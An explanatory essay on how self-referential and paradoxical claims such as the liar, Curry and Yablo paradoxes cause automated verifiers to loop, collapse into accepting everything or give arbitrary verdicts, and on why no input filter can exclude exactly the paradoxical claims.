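# Self-referential and paradoxical claims in automated verification: how they break verifiers and how input filters exclude them

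## How claims about truth make a verifier loop, accept everything or answer arbitrarily

An automated verifier is a program or language model that takes in a claim and returns a verdict on it. Mathematicians use verifiers to check proofs, web services use them to check incoming data, and companies use them to check what their chatbots tell customers. Most claims concern something outside the verification process, such as a number, a customer's record or a step in a calculation. A small minority concern the claim itself, the truth of other claims, or the verdict the verifier is about to return. The best-known example is the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which philosophers have discussed since antiquity.

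A verifier given the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", may compute without end, or it may derive a contradiction and from then on accept any claim. Given the closely related sentence "This sentence is true", it may return a verdict that reflects only how the programmer happened to write the code. An input filter, a check that runs before verification and decides whether to admit a claim, can keep such sentences out. Whoever builds the filter has to know which claims cause which failure and which only resemble them, because many sentences that refer to themselves are as easy to check as any other.

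### What a verifier does and where a filter sits

Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers. A program such as Lean takes a mathematical statement and a proof written in a formal language, and accepts the statement only if every step follows by the rules of that language. A data validator only compares a piece of data with a schema, a written description of what such data should look like. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, 2026), a draft standard for the widely used JSON data format, describes validation as applying a schema's rules to determine whether an input lies in the set that the schema allows. The validator in effect tests the claim "this record fits this description" and returns yes or no.

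People also use language models as judges, giving the model a claim and a list of permitted verdicts and treating its reply as the verdict. Such a judge will nearly always stop, because its replies have a maximum length, but its design doesn't guarantee that its verdicts will be consistent with one another.

Some products combine the two approaches. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's written rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps. First, several language models translate the question and answer into formal logic. Then a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks the translation against the rules. Suppose an employee writes that they work full-time and have 18 months of service, and asks about parental leave. The chatbot replies that they are eligible.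 The translation records full-time status as true and tenure as 18. The solver finds a rule granting leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months of service, and the service returns VALID. AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound and warns that errors come mostly from the translation.

The filter comes before the verifier. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that content filters and topic policies block or allow a text, while the reasoning checks form a separate verification layer. That layer validates exactly what it receives, including manipulated content, so it has to handle any troublesome claim the filter doesn't stop on its own.

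### Eight specimen claims

Eight claims are enough to show the range of cases that a filter meets.

| Name | Wording | What its value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count claim | "This sentence has five words" | The number of words in the sentence |
| Version claim | "This verifier runs version 4 of its software" | The software on the machine |
| Liar | "This sentence is false" | Its own truth |
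| Truth-teller | "This sentence is true" | Its own truth |
| Curry claim | "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 2" | Its own truth, and an equation |
| Three-claim cycle | A: B is true. B: C is false. C: A is false and B is true | The truth of the claims in the cycle |
| Rejection claim | "The verifier will reject this claim" | The verifier's own verdict |
| Sealed claim | "Anyone who disputes this claim thereby confirms it" | How disputes bear on it as evidence |

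The word-count claim refers to itself but causes no trouble. A program counts the words, finds five and returns "true", without first having to determine whether the sentence is true. False claims of this kind cause no trouble either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is false but not paradoxical. The version claim is about the verifier rather than the sentence, but it can also be checked directly, by looking up the version number. Self-description is a useful name for self-reference that a verifier can check without first determining the claim's own truth value.

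To check the liar, the truth-teller or the Curry claim, a verifier must already know whether that claim is true, which is what it is trying to determine. The three-claim cycle creates the same problem across three sentences, none of which refers to itself. The rejection claim resembles the liar but refers to the verifier's verdict instead of to truth, so its truth value depends on what the verifier does. The sealed claim may involve no contradiction, but its wording makes every objection count as support.

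The word "this" doesn't reliably show which class a claim belongs in. The word-count claim contains it, and a liar sentence can be written without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) repeats an example from the philosopher Charles Parsons, in which someone standing in room 101, without realising it, writes on the blackboard there "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true".

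### The three-claim cycle on paper

A dependency graph shows how claims about truth hang together. It has a point for each claim and an arrow from that claim to every claim whose truth it mentions. For the three-claim cycle it looks like this:

```
A ----> B <----> C
^                |
|                |
+----------------+
```

A has an arrow to B, B has an arrow to C, and C has arrows back to both A and B. The diagram contains two loops, one through all three claims and one between B and C. The liar and the truth-teller have identical graphs, each a single point with an arrow to itself. The word-count claim is a point with no arrows.

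Three claims, each true or false, have eight possible assignments of values. An assignment is consistent if each claim's assigned value matches the value that follows from its content under that assignment. Here, A should have the same value as B, B should have the opposite value to C, and C should be true only if A is false and B is true.

| Assigned values (A, B, C) | Values worked out from them | Claims that disagree |
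|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | true, false, false | B, C |
| **true, true, false** | **true, true, false** | **none** |
| true, false, true | false, false, false | A, C |
| true, false, false | false, true, false | A, B |
| false, true, true | true, false, true | A, B |
| false, true, false | true, true, true | A, C |
| false, false, true | false, false, false | C |
| false, false, false | false, true, false | B |

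The only consistent assignment makes A and B true and C false. A and B must share a value. If both were false, C would also be false, because C requires B to be true. But B reads "C is false", so B would then be true, which is a contradiction. A and B are therefore both true, which makes C false. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026), a study of how language models judge such systems, opens with this cycle because it looks as tangled as the liar paradox but has a definite answer.

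### Looping

The table required a search through every assignment, and few programmers would start there. The obvious design is recursive. To find the value of a claim, find the values of the claims it mentions and combine them:

```
value(claim):
    if the claim mentions no claim's truth:
        check the facts and return the result
    otherwise:
        call value() on each claim it mentions
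        combine the results and return that
```

For the claim "It is true that 2 + 2 = 4" this takes two calls. The outer claim mentions the truth of the inner one, the inner one is arithmetic, and the result travels back up. Now give the program the liar. The liar mentions the truth of a claim, so the program calls value() on that claim, intending to return the opposite. The claim is the liar again. The second call finds itself where the first one was and makes a third:

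value(liar) = not value(liar) = not not value(liar) = …

The contradiction in the liar plays no part in this. The program never gets far enough to compare two answers and find that they clash. The truth-teller, which contains no contradiction, unfolds into value(truth-teller) = value(truth-teller) = … and runs just as long. So does the three-claim cycle, where A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for both of the others. Bae offers a comparison from school algebra. Substitute 2x − 3 for x in the equation x = 2x − 3, then do it again in the result, and the substitution never ends, although x = 3 solves the equation. (Logicians, following Saul Kripke, call a claim grounded if working upwards from facts that do not involve truth eventually settles it, and none of these claims is.)

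Whether an operator sees a crash or an endless loop depends on how the programmer wrote the recursion. If each call waits in memory for the next, the program runs out of memory and crashes. If the loop keeps no record of its steps, it occupies the processor until someone kills it. Circular references among data rules have caused both failures: GitLab's *GHSA-xf7x-x43h-rpqh* (2026) describes an endless loop in the library json_repair, and OSV's *CVE-2026-49451* describes a crash in a Microsoft library.

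A programmer could avoid recursion by having the program guess a value for every claim, work out new values from the guess, and repeat until nothing changes. On the liar, the value flips between true and false forever. The method can also fail on the three-claim cycle, even though that cycle has a stable answer. As the middle column of the table above shows, the program moves from "true, true, true" to "true, false, false", then to "false, true, false", then back to "true, true, true". The other four wrong guesses lead into the same loop, so the program finds the solution from only one of the eight possible starting points, the solution itself.

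A time limit stops the looping in all these designs but doesn't remove its cause. It also gives the same result for the liar, which has no answer, as for the cycle, which has one.

### Collapse

Many verifiers hold a stock of accepted statements and draw conclusions from it by rules of logic, rather than tracing truth values from claim to claim. If the statements may use the word "true", the verifier needs rules for that word as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the liar paradox calls the two usual rules capture and release. Capture permits the step from a claim to the statement that the claim is true, and release permits the step back. Both rules look beyond dispute, since anyone who accepts that snow is white will accept that "snow is white" is true, and vice versa.

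We call the liar sentence L and assume for now that "false" and "not true" mean the same thing. The two rules then produce a contradiction as follows.

1. Either L is true or L is not true. This is the law of excluded middle.
2. Suppose L is true. Release gives L itself, which reads "L is not true". On this supposition L is both true and not true.
3. Suppose instead that L is not true. That statement is L, word for word, so capture gives "L is true". Again L is both.
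4. Each of the two cases yields the same contradiction, and one of them must hold, so the contradiction holds outright. This is reasoning by cases.

Giving a verifier a third verdict for L, "neither true nor false", works for "This sentence is false" but fails for "This sentence is not true". A claim that is neither true nor false is not true, which is exactly the content of the second sentence, so the argument starts again. According to the encyclopedia's entry, stopping this version takes further assumptions about how "not" behaves, as well as the extra verdict.

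In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and of most software, every claim follows from a claim and its denial. This principle is called explosion, and proving it takes only two ordinary rules. A single contradiction about an odd sentence is therefore enough to prove an unrelated claim such as "The bridge can carry forty tonnes".

1. L is true. (First half of the contradiction.)
2. L is not true. (Second half.)
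3. L is true, or the bridge can carry forty tonnes. (From line 1, because an "or" statement holds whenever one side holds.)
4. The bridge can carry forty tonnes. (From lines 2 and 3, because if one side of an "or" statement fails, the other side must hold.)

The argument used no facts about bridges, so four lines of the same form also prove that the bridge cannot carry forty tonnes. Logicians call a theory trivial when it includes every claim that its language can express. A trivial verifier is in one respect worse than a crashed one, because it keeps returning verdicts promptly and all of them are "true".

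Solvers can fail in the same way. To test whether a claim follows from a set of rules, a solver commonly adds the claim's denial to the rules and looks for values that satisfy them all. If no such values exist, the claim follows. But if the rules contradict one another, no values can satisfy them, so every claim passes. A careful design therefore checks separately for contradictory premises. AWS documents a service that returns the verdict IMPOSSIBLE in such cases, for example when one rule makes the user eligible for parental leave unconditionally and the input describes the user as ineligible.

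The Curry claim leads to the same result with fewer assumptions. The American logician Haskell Curry published the original form of the paradox in 1942. The informal argument below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), with a false equation as the conclusion. Let K be the sentence "If K is true, then 1 = 2".

| Line | Statement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K is true | Assumption, for the sake of argument |
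| 2 | If K is true, then 1 = 2 | Release, from line 1: this conditional is K |
| 3 | 1 = 2 | Modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2: given "if P then Q" and P, infer Q |
| 4 | If K is true, then 1 = 2 | Conditional proof: line 3 followed from line 1, so drop the assumption and keep the "if … then" |
| 5 | K is true | Capture, from line 4: this conditional is K |
| 6 | 1 = 2 | Modus ponens, from lines 4 and 5 |

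Line 6 depends on no assumptions, because the argument's only assumption was line 1 and line 4 discharged it. Every step would still work with any other statement in place of "1 = 2", so people can prove any statement in a language that lets them write Curry claims freely.

No line of the argument above contains the word "not" or appeals to excluded middle or explosion. Some philosophers defend logics that reject explosion, which keeps the liar's contradiction from spreading, but adopting such a logic is not enough to protect a verifier from the Curry claim. To block the Curry derivation as well, a logic must give up some principle about "if". One common candidate is contraction, which lets a reasoner use a single assumption twice. The argument above uses line 1 twice, first to obtain line 2 and then to draw line 3 from line 2. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy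 entry, a theory proves any statement π if it contains a sentence interchangeable with "if this sentence, then π", lets every sentence follow from itself, and obeys modus ponens and contraction.

The derivation works even if nobody has accepted K beforehand, because it requires only that K belong to the language and that the rules for "true" apply to it. A verifier that files an incoming claim as "unverified" and then reasons about it under those rules is therefore already vulnerable to the derivation, which is a good argument for filtering claims before any reasoning.

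Proof checkers are largely safe from this problem because their formal languages have no word for truth that obeys capture and release for every sentence. Such a word would let one infer from any sentence that it is true, and infer the sentence from the claim that it is true. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that a theory with ordinary arithmetic becomes inconsistent if it contains a word like this. Verifiers that take claims in ordinary language are exposed, because "true" can be applied there to any claim.

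### Arbitrary verdicts

The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", leads to no contradiction. If it is true, then what it says holds, and if it is false, then what it says does not hold. Both values are therefore consistent, and no measurement or record supports one over the other.

A verifier that must answer will answer all the same. The recursive program from the section on looping would run for ever on the truth-teller, so suppose its programmer adds a guard. When a call arrives at a claim that the program is already evaluating, the guard returns a default value and the computation carries on. This is a sensible-looking repair, and the program now always stops. Working through the specimens by hand gives these verdicts, with each claim evaluated from a fresh start:

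| Claim | Verdict if the default is "false" | Verdict if the default is "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | false | true |
| Liar | true | false |
| Curry claim | true | false |
| Three-claim cycle (A, B, C) | true, true, false | true, true, false |

On the truth-teller, the program returns its default. On the liar, it returns the opposite, so the default "false", which seems cautious, makes it accept the liar as true. If a later stage of the system reasons from accepted claims, it can derive a contradiction from the liar by release, and then any claim by explosion. The guard therefore stops the program from hanging but can lead the system to accept everything. The program also accepts the Curry claim under this default, and "1 = 2" follows from that acceptance by one application of release and one of modus ponens.

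The program evaluates the three-claim cycle correctly under both defaults, but only because it starts afresh for each claim. While evaluating C under the default "true", it gets "false" for both A and B. If it stored these intermediate results to save time, it would report all three claims as false, which is inconsistent.

Circular policies can produce the truth-teller's problem without any mention of "this sentence". Bae notes that such systems arise among rules and specifications that refer to one another. Let P be the claim "Q is false" and Q the claim "P is false". Either claim can be true if the other is false, and nothing decides which. The guarded program with default "false", asked about each from a fresh start, returns "false" for both, which matches neither solution. If it stores its results, whichever claim it is asked about first comes out false and the other true.

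Arbitrary answers are harder to notice than the other failures because they leave no timeout in the log and no contradiction for a consistency check to find. Two copies of the same verifier with different defaults or evaluation orders can disagree indefinitely, even though a tester could find no mistake in either.

### Four labels, and cycles with none, one or several solutions

All of these cases fit a single scheme, stated by Bae, provided that there are finitely many claims and each is either true or false. The values of *n* claims form a list *x* of zeros and ones. For each claim, a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" gives the value the claim should have if the values in *x* are correct. Together, these formulas turn *x* into a new list *F*(*x*). An assignment is consistent when *x* = *F*(*x*), the comparison made in each row of the first table of assignments. To label a claim,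 one collects all the consistent assignments and checks what value the claim takes in them.

| Label | Condition | Specimens |
|---|---|---|
| True | At least one consistent assignment exists, and the claim is true in all of them | Word-count claim; A and B in the cycle |
| False | At least one exists, and the claim is false in all of them | C in the cycle |
| More than one possible value | The claim is true in some and false in others | Truth-teller |
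| No consistent value | No consistent assignment exists | Liar; Curry claim |

The last two describe a finite problem and are not additional truth values, so they do not bring back the paradox of "This sentence is not true", which has no consistent value. Commercial verifiers draw a similar distinction for other reasons. In the AWS service, SATISFIABLE means that a claim could be true or false depending on conditions the input leaves open, IMPOSSIBLE means that the premises or rules conflict, and TOO_COMPLEX means, in effect, that the service declines to answer.

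A claim's label depends on the system that contains it. If a batch contains one liar sentence, no assignment of truth values to the whole batch is consistent, so by the definition every claim in it is labeled "no consistent value", including "2 + 2 = 4". Dividing the dependency graph into parts with no arrows between them and labeling each part separately limits the problem to the claims connected to the liar sentence.

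The Curry claim gets its label because of its ending. On the usual truth-table reading, an "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. With "1 = 2" at the end, assuming the claim is true makes it false and assuming it is false makes it true, as with the liar. If the ending is changed to "1 = 1" and the self-reference is kept, the claim comes out true whichever value is assumed, so it has exactly one consistent value.

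Cycles in the dependency graph don't determine the label either. A finite system without a cycle always has exactly one consistent assignment, because each claim's value is settled once the claims it depends on are settled. Every paradox among finitely many claims therefore involves a cycle. (Stephen Yablo constructed a paradox without one, but it needs an infinite sequence of sentences, each declaring all the later ones untrue.) But not every cycle produces a paradox. If A and B stay as they are in the three-claim cycle, and C is reworded but still mentions only A and B, the number of solutions can change even though the graph stays the same.

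| Wording of C | Consistent assignments |
|---|---|
| "A is false and B is true" | One: A and B true, C false |
| "A is false and B is false" | Two: A and B true, C false; or A and B false, C true |
| "A is true and B is true" | None |

A circular claim may therefore be paradoxical, undetermined or definite. Bae built 144 circular systems of four to six items for the study, 36 for each of the four labels. The language models in the study often labeled solvable cycles as contradictory. A program can classify systems of this size correctly by trying every assignment of truth values, at most 64 of them. The number of assignments doubles with each additional claim and passes a million at twenty claims.

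## Why no filter can exclude exactly the paradoxical claims

Trying every assignment works after somebody has written out which claims mention which. A filter has to start from raw text, and its simplest test is to search for phrases such as "this sentence" and "this claim". The word-count claim and the blackboard in room 101 showed that this search rejects harmless claims and admits liar sentences. Longer lists of phrases don't fix this, because logicians know several ways to build a paradox from ordinary phrases. And if the language can describe computer programs, a short proof shows that no filter can separate the paradoxical claims from the rest.

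### Paradoxes without "this sentence"

Some people have argued that "This sentence is false" isn't about anything. If the phrase "this sentence" stood for a sentence, one could put a quotation of that sentence in its place. Doing so gives: "This sentence is false" is false. The longer sentence is about the shorter one, not about itself. The American philosopher Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, met this objection with a liar that doesn't need the phrase. A common shortened wording is:

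"Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

The subject of the sentence above is a string of seven words in quotation marks. The rest of the sentence means that putting the string's own quotation in front of it produces a falsehood. But doing so produces the quoted words followed by the same words without quotation marks, which is the sentence above. The sentence is therefore true if and only if it is false.

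A filter could reject sentences that repeat a quoted phrase, but a writer can also refer to a sentence by its number or location. In a database of claims, "Claim 4071 is false" is paradoxical in row 4071 but an ordinary claim in most other rows.

A paradox can also arise between two claims. Suppose the front of a card reads "The sentence on the back is true" and the back reads "The sentence on the front is false". If the front is true, so is the back, which makes the front false. If the front is false, so is the back, which makes the front true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces puzzles of this structure back to John Buridan in the fourteenth century. Either sentence would be an ordinary claim if the other side of its card read "Snow is white", so a filter that checks claims one at a time can't catch the pair. The filter has to keep a record of the claims it has admitted, and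 its decision on the second sentence then depends on the first.

A filter with such a memory could draw the dependency graph and reject any claim that closes a cycle. It would reject the solvable three-claim cycle along with the card, and it would still miss the paradox that Stephen Yablo published in 1985. His *Paradox without Self-Reference* considers an infinite list of sentences S1, S2, S3 and so on. Each one reads "All the sentences after this one in the list are untrue", but with its own number in place of "this one".

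1. Suppose that some sentence in the list, say S5, is true. Then S6 and everything after it are untrue.
2. But if everything after S6 is untrue, S6 is true, which contradicts step 1. So S5 is untrue, and the same argument applies to every other sentence in the list.
3. If every sentence is untrue, then everything after S1 is untrue, which makes S1 true. This contradicts step 2.

Every arrow in the graph of this list points forwards, so a program that looks for cycles finds none. Philosophers still dispute whether the list is self-referential in some hidden way, but the program's result is the same either way.

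No verifier receives infinitely many claims one by one, but one short rule can generate the whole list: "For every number n, claim n reads: every claim with a number above n is untrue." Testing samples of the list doesn't reveal the paradox, because every finite beginning of the list has a consistent assignment of truth values, although the whole list has none. If the list stops after claim 100, for example, that claim is true because no claims follow it, and the other 99 are false.

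Mathematicians cannot yet fully describe which infinite patterns produce paradoxes. In *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect*, Dyrkolbotn, the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 and Walicki (2026) study systems in which each claim denies every claim it mentions. If each claim mentions only finitely many others, a paradox requires a cycle of odd length. If claims can mention infinitely many others, a paradox can occur without an odd cycle, depending on the pattern. In Yablo's list, each sentence denies all later ones, so S1 leads to S3 both directly, in one step, and through S2, in two. If each sentence instead denied only the later sentences an odd number of places away, there would be no paradox, because the odd-numbered sentences could all be true and the even-numbered ones false. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues proved, with a check in Lean, that for a large class of infinite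 graphs, a paradox without odd cycles requires infinitely many such conflicts between odd and even paths along an endless chain. The question is still open for graphs whose endless chains go in uncountably many directions.

### Self-reference from arithmetic alone

Even if a designer bans quotation, row numbers and every other explicit device for mentioning sentences, a language that contains arithmetic still allows self-reference, because numbers can encode sentences. A construction that goes back to Kurt Gödel's 1931 work takes any property P that the language can express and builds a sentence G that is true exactly when P holds of G.

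1. Give every expression in the language a code number. The bytes of a text file, read as one long number, would do. Operations on text then become calculations on numbers.
2. Define a calculation d. Given a number n, d finds the formula with code n, writes the number n in place of the formula's variable x, and returns the code of the result. A computer can do this mechanically, and arithmetic can express anything that a computer can calculate.
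3. Let B(x) be the formula "P holds of d(x)", and let b be its code number.
4. Let G be the sentence B(b), which reads "P holds of d(b)".
5. Now work out d(b). The formula with code b is B(x), and writing b in place of x gives B(b), which is G. So d(b) is the code number of G, and G is true exactly when P holds of G's own code number.

The calculation d plays the same role for numbers as "preceded by its quotation" plays for Quine's phrase. Logicians call the general result the diagonal lemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for every formula P(x), any theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove that some sentence G is equivalent to P applied to G's code. G is a liar sentence if P(x) means "x is the code of an untrue sentence", and a Curry claim if P(x) means "x is the code of a sentence whose truth would imply 1 = 2".

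G contains no word such as "this" and no name of a sentence, only numbers, sums and products, plus whatever vocabulary P needs. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, concluded that Gödel had made self-referential sentences as legitimate as arithmetic itself. A designer who wants to ban all self-reference therefore has to ban arithmetic too. The other ingredient of the liar is the word "true", and removing it would also exclude remarks such as "Everything in the witness's statement is true". (Alfred Tarski's alternative was to split "true" into a hierarchy of levels.)

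### Ordinary remarks and unlucky facts

People built all the paradoxes above on purpose, but Kripke showed that a paradox can also arise by accident, from remarks that nobody would think of filtering. His example concerns Richard Nixon and the Watergate scandal. A man called Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Suppose that this is Jones's only remark about Watergate and that Nixon has made four other assertions about it.

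| Nixon's other four assertions | Jones's remark | Nixon's remark about Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Three true, one false | False | False |
| One true, three false | True | True |
| Two true, two false | No consistent value | No consistent value |

In the last row, Nixon's remark about Jones determines whether most of Nixon's five assertions are false. If Jones's remark is true, so is Nixon's, and then only two of the five are false, which makes Jones wrong. If Jones's remark is false, so is Nixon's, and then three of the five are false, which makes Jones right. The wording is the same in all three rows. Kripke concluded that no "sieve" working on the form or meaning of sentences can remove the bad ones and keep the good ones.

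Speakers may not realize that their claims are paradoxical. Kripke repeats a story in which Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore had said was true, his answer was paradoxical rather than simply false. The same can happen in a conversation with a customer-service chatbot, when a user complains, "Most of your answers today were wrong", and one of those answers was "Everything you have told me today is correct."

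A filter can also refuse too much, as Kripke's second pair of remarks shows. John Dean, formerly Nixon's White House lawyer, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each remark covers the other, so the dependency graph contains a cycle. If any of Dean's other statements about Watergate is true, Nixon's remark is false, and a verifier can establish this without first evaluating Dean's remark. Dean's remark is then true if all of Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are false, and false otherwise. Both remarks are therefore grounded, but a filter that refused every cycle would exclude them. If all the other statements by both men are false, the two remarks deny each other, and either could be the true one. The filter can't distinguish these cases without checking the other statements, which is the verifier's job.

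### A claim that depends on whether a program halts

Kripke's argument leaves room for a filter that investigates the facts as well as the wording. Some facts, however, are beyond any program, even one with unlimited time and memory. Let M be a computer program, and let S be the claim:

S: "Program M halts, and S is false."

An "and" statement is true only if both of its parts are true. There are two cases.

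- **M never halts.** The first part is false, so S is false whatever the second part amounts to. S has exactly one consistent value and is harmless.
- **M halts.** The first part is true and drops out, which leaves "S is false". S is a liar.

So S is paradoxical if and only if M halts. Suppose there were an exact filter, one that always returns an answer, refuses every paradoxical claim and admits every other. We could then find out whether any given program halts by writing S for that program and checking whether the filter refuses it. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. An exact filter therefore cannot exist for a language that can express claims like S.

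For any particular filter, one can even construct a claim that it gets wrong. A program can contain a description of its own text, by a trick much like Quine's, so a programmer who has a copy of the filter can write M as follows:

```
M:
    write out the claim S: "Program M halts, and S is false"
    run the filter on S
    if the filter admits S:   stop
    if the filter refuses S:  loop forever
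```

If the filter admits S, then M halts, so S is paradoxical and should have been excluded. If the filter rejects S, then M never halts, so S is merely false and should have been admitted. If the filter never returns an answer on S, it fails in a different way. Making the filter more sophisticated doesn't help, because the programmer can copy the new version into M.

### What Tarski's and Burgess's theorems add

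The halting argument rules out an exact filter that runs as a program. Tarski's undefinability theorem also rules out a precise definition of "paradoxical", written in arithmetic, that programs could approximate. Trinity College Dublin's *Tarski's theorem* states that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. The proof is a short application of the diagonal lemma. If there were such a formula, the lemma would give an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not hold of its code number, and so exactly when the sentence is not true.

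If we replace "Program M halts" in S with an arbitrary sentence A of arithmetic, the new claim, "A, and this claim is false", is paradoxical if and only if A is true. An arithmetical definition of "paradoxical" would therefore give an arithmetical definition of truth, which Tarski proved impossible. This argument rules out more filters than the halting argument does. Even a filter with access to an imaginary device that answered every question about halting would fail, because arithmetic can define everything that such a filter could decide.

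A cautious designer may instead try to admit exactly the grounded claims. This would exclude the truth-teller as well as the liar, and it matches how a verifier works, upwards from facts. *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth* (Speranski, 2017) restates a 1986 result by the logician John Burgess on how complex this target is. Kripke's construction builds up a set of truths in stages until it reaches a fixed point, and that set is Π¹₁-complete.

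A set of numbers is Π¹₁ if it can be defined in the form "for every set X of numbers, …", where the rest is ordinary arithmetic about X. Such a set is complete if a program can translate membership in any other Π¹₁ set into membership in it. Every set that arithmetic can define is Π¹₁, so the grounded truths are harder to recognise than any of those sets. The same holds for the set of all grounded sentences, which can be shown by joining a sentence A to the liar with "or". In Kripke's standard scheme, the compound is true if A is true and otherwise never gets a value, so it is grounded exactly when A is a grounded truth.

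A typical Π¹₁-complete problem is to decide whether every path through an infinitely branching tree ends. Groundedness is a similar problem, because a verifier has to check that every chain of dependencies between claims ends. Other definitions of truth don't make an exact filter possible either. Burgess surveyed many of them, and the philosopher Kremer summarises their complexities as ranging from Π¹₁, or its dual Σ¹₁, up to the next level of the same hierarchy.

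### Finite batches

These limits do not apply to a finite batch of claims whose factual parts the filter can already check. Exhaustive search is exact for such a batch, but slow. According to *More on discrete convexity* (2023), Václav Chvátal proved in 1973 that deciding whether a finite directed graph has a kernel is NP-complete. For a batch in which each claim denies every claim it mentions, a kernel is the set of true claims in a consistent assignment. NP-complete means that a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and that any method that always found one quickly could be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Exhaustive search takes exponential time, but nobody has published a proof that every exact method must.

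In practice a filter can pass the question to a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of "or" conditions. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026) describes a known translation for batches of this kind. For every arrow in the dependency graph, the claims at its two ends must not both be true. For every claim, either the claim itself or at least one of the claims it mentions must be true. For example, let A be the claim "B is false", B the claim "C is false", and C the claim "A is false". An arrow joins every pair, so the first rule allows at most one true claim. The second rule requires at least one true claim in every pair, and therefore at least two of the three. No assignment satisfies both rules, so the solver reports a paradox.

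Solvers can often handle far larger batches than exhaustive search can, but nobody can guarantee their running time. A busy service will set a time limit, and if the solver has not determined by then whether the batch is paradoxical, the filter must admit or refuse it anyway.

### Choosing which mistake to make

A rich language is one that contains a word for truth and can describe arbitrary programs or all of arithmetic. A filter for such a language that always answers can be sound, meaning it never admits a paradoxical claim, or complete, meaning it never refuses a harmless one, but it cannot be both.

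Claims of the form of S show the drawback of each choice. One filter runs program M for a million steps and refuses S only if M halts within that time. It is complete on these claims because it never refuses an S whose program runs forever, but it admits a paradoxical S whenever M halts after more than a million steps. Another filter refuses every claim of this form. It is sound, but it also refuses every S whose program runs forever, even though those claims are merely false.

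Every filter for a rich language makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could add them all to its code as exceptions and obtain an exact filter, which is impossible. Exceptions can still correct individual mistakes, so any sound filter can be extended to admit a few more harmless claims and remain sound.

Whether it is worse to admit a paradoxical claim or to reject a harmless one depends on what the verifier does with the claims it receives. A verifier that draws conclusions from its accepted claims needs a sound filter, one that admits no paradoxical claims, because a single liar sentence can make every claim provable. If the verifier instead checks each claim in isolation, under a time limit, a paradoxical claim can affect only its own verdict, so the filter can admit more. A designer who can tolerate neither mistake has to restrict the language,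 for instance to finite batches in which "true" applies only to claims in the batch and the filter can look up every other fact.

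## Rejecting claims by their form

Any filter for a rich language will make mistakes. If a verifier reasons from the claims it accepts, its filter's only mistakes should be rejecting harmless claims. Designers usually achieve this with a filter that ignores the facts and checks only form, which means which claims mention which others and whether they affirm or deny them. This check is fast and always finishes, but it rejects every claim with a suspicious form, including many that are harmless given the facts.

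### Banning every cycle

The strictest of these filters draws the dependency graph and refuses every claim that lies on a cycle. Open Policy Agent, a program that companies use to decide who may do what in their computer systems, applies this ban to its rules. In its rule language, Rego, a rule may not refer to itself, either directly or through other rules. Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* gives the reason: people should know in advance that evaluating a policy will end, and recursive references can't guarantee that. The compiler, which checks the rules before they run, rejects this pair and prints the cycle it found:

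```
rule_a := rule_b
rule_b := rule_a
```

The pair is a truth-teller in two parts, since each rule's value depends only on the other's. A ban on cycles also excludes the liar, the Curry claim and the three-claim cycle. It allows the word-count claim and the version claim, which have no arrows. It also allows the rejection claim and the sealed claim, because the arrows record only mentions of truth. A verifier therefore needs other defences against those two. Checking for cycles takes time proportional to the number of claims and arrows, and a simple recursive program can then evaluate any finite batch that passes.

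Besides solvable cycles, the ban excludes some claims that aren't circular at all, because a filter often can't tell exactly which claims a claim mentions. A Rego rule can look up another rule by a name supplied in the user's request, as in `rule := data[input.path]`. If the request supplies the name of the package that contains this rule, the rule refers to itself. The name isn't available at compile time, so the compiler reports that the rule "may be recursive" and rejects it. The compiler also rejects a rule that loops over a list of names including its own package, even if a later condition in the rule would exclude that name, because it doesn't analyse such conditions. A filter for ordinary language has the same problem with "Everything Jones says is true", and the safe solution is again to draw an arrow to every claim that the remark might cover.

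Rego has no exemption for a refused rule, but a policy writer can rewrite the rule so that the reference starts with a fixed name that differs from the rule's own package, as in `data.children[input.path]`. The compiler then accepts the rule because no request can create a cycle.

### Levels of truth

Logicians first used levels to block a paradox about sets. Bertrand Russell discovered in 1901 that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly when it is not. His remedy was a theory of types. In the simplified version now taught, individual things are at the bottom, sets of things are one level up, sets of those sets are one level above that, and so on. "x is a member of y" is allowed only if y is exactly one level above x, so "x is a member of x" is not allowed.

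Alfred Tarski treated truth in a similar way in the 1930s. Claims at level 0 don't mention truth. The word "true" is split into true₀, true₁, true₂ and so on. Each of these words applies only to claims at its own level or lower, and a claim that uses one is at least one level higher than the word. "This sentence is not true₀" is therefore a claim at level 1, to which true₀ doesn't apply, so a filter can reject it as badly formed. The filter can reject versions with higher subscripts for the same reason.

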